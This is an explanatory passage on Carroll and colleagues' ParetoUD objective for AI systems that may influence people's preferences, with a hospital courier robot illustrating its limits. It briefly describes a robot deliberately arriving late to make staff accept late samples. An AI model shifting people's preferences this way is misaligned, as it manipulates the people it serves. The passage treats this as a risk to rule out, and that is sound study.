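Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then rules out any policy that another acceptable policy could improve on under one set without being worse under another. This avoids deciding which preferences are legitimate, but when the possible preferences conflict, doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. The researchers conclude that every objective faces this trade-off, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends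 whose wishes change.

The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer knows how preferences change and what "doing nothing" means. "Doing nothing" might be hard to define in a hospital, since a courier robot that stays at its charger also affects the ward. The model also can't directly represent how someone feels about a change in her own preferences. The designer can at least ask the staff, before the robot starts work, whether they would mind if it got them used to late samples. If they would, she can forbid the robot to raise L by being late deliberately, but still let the staff revise L if they learn that the laboratory handles late samples well.
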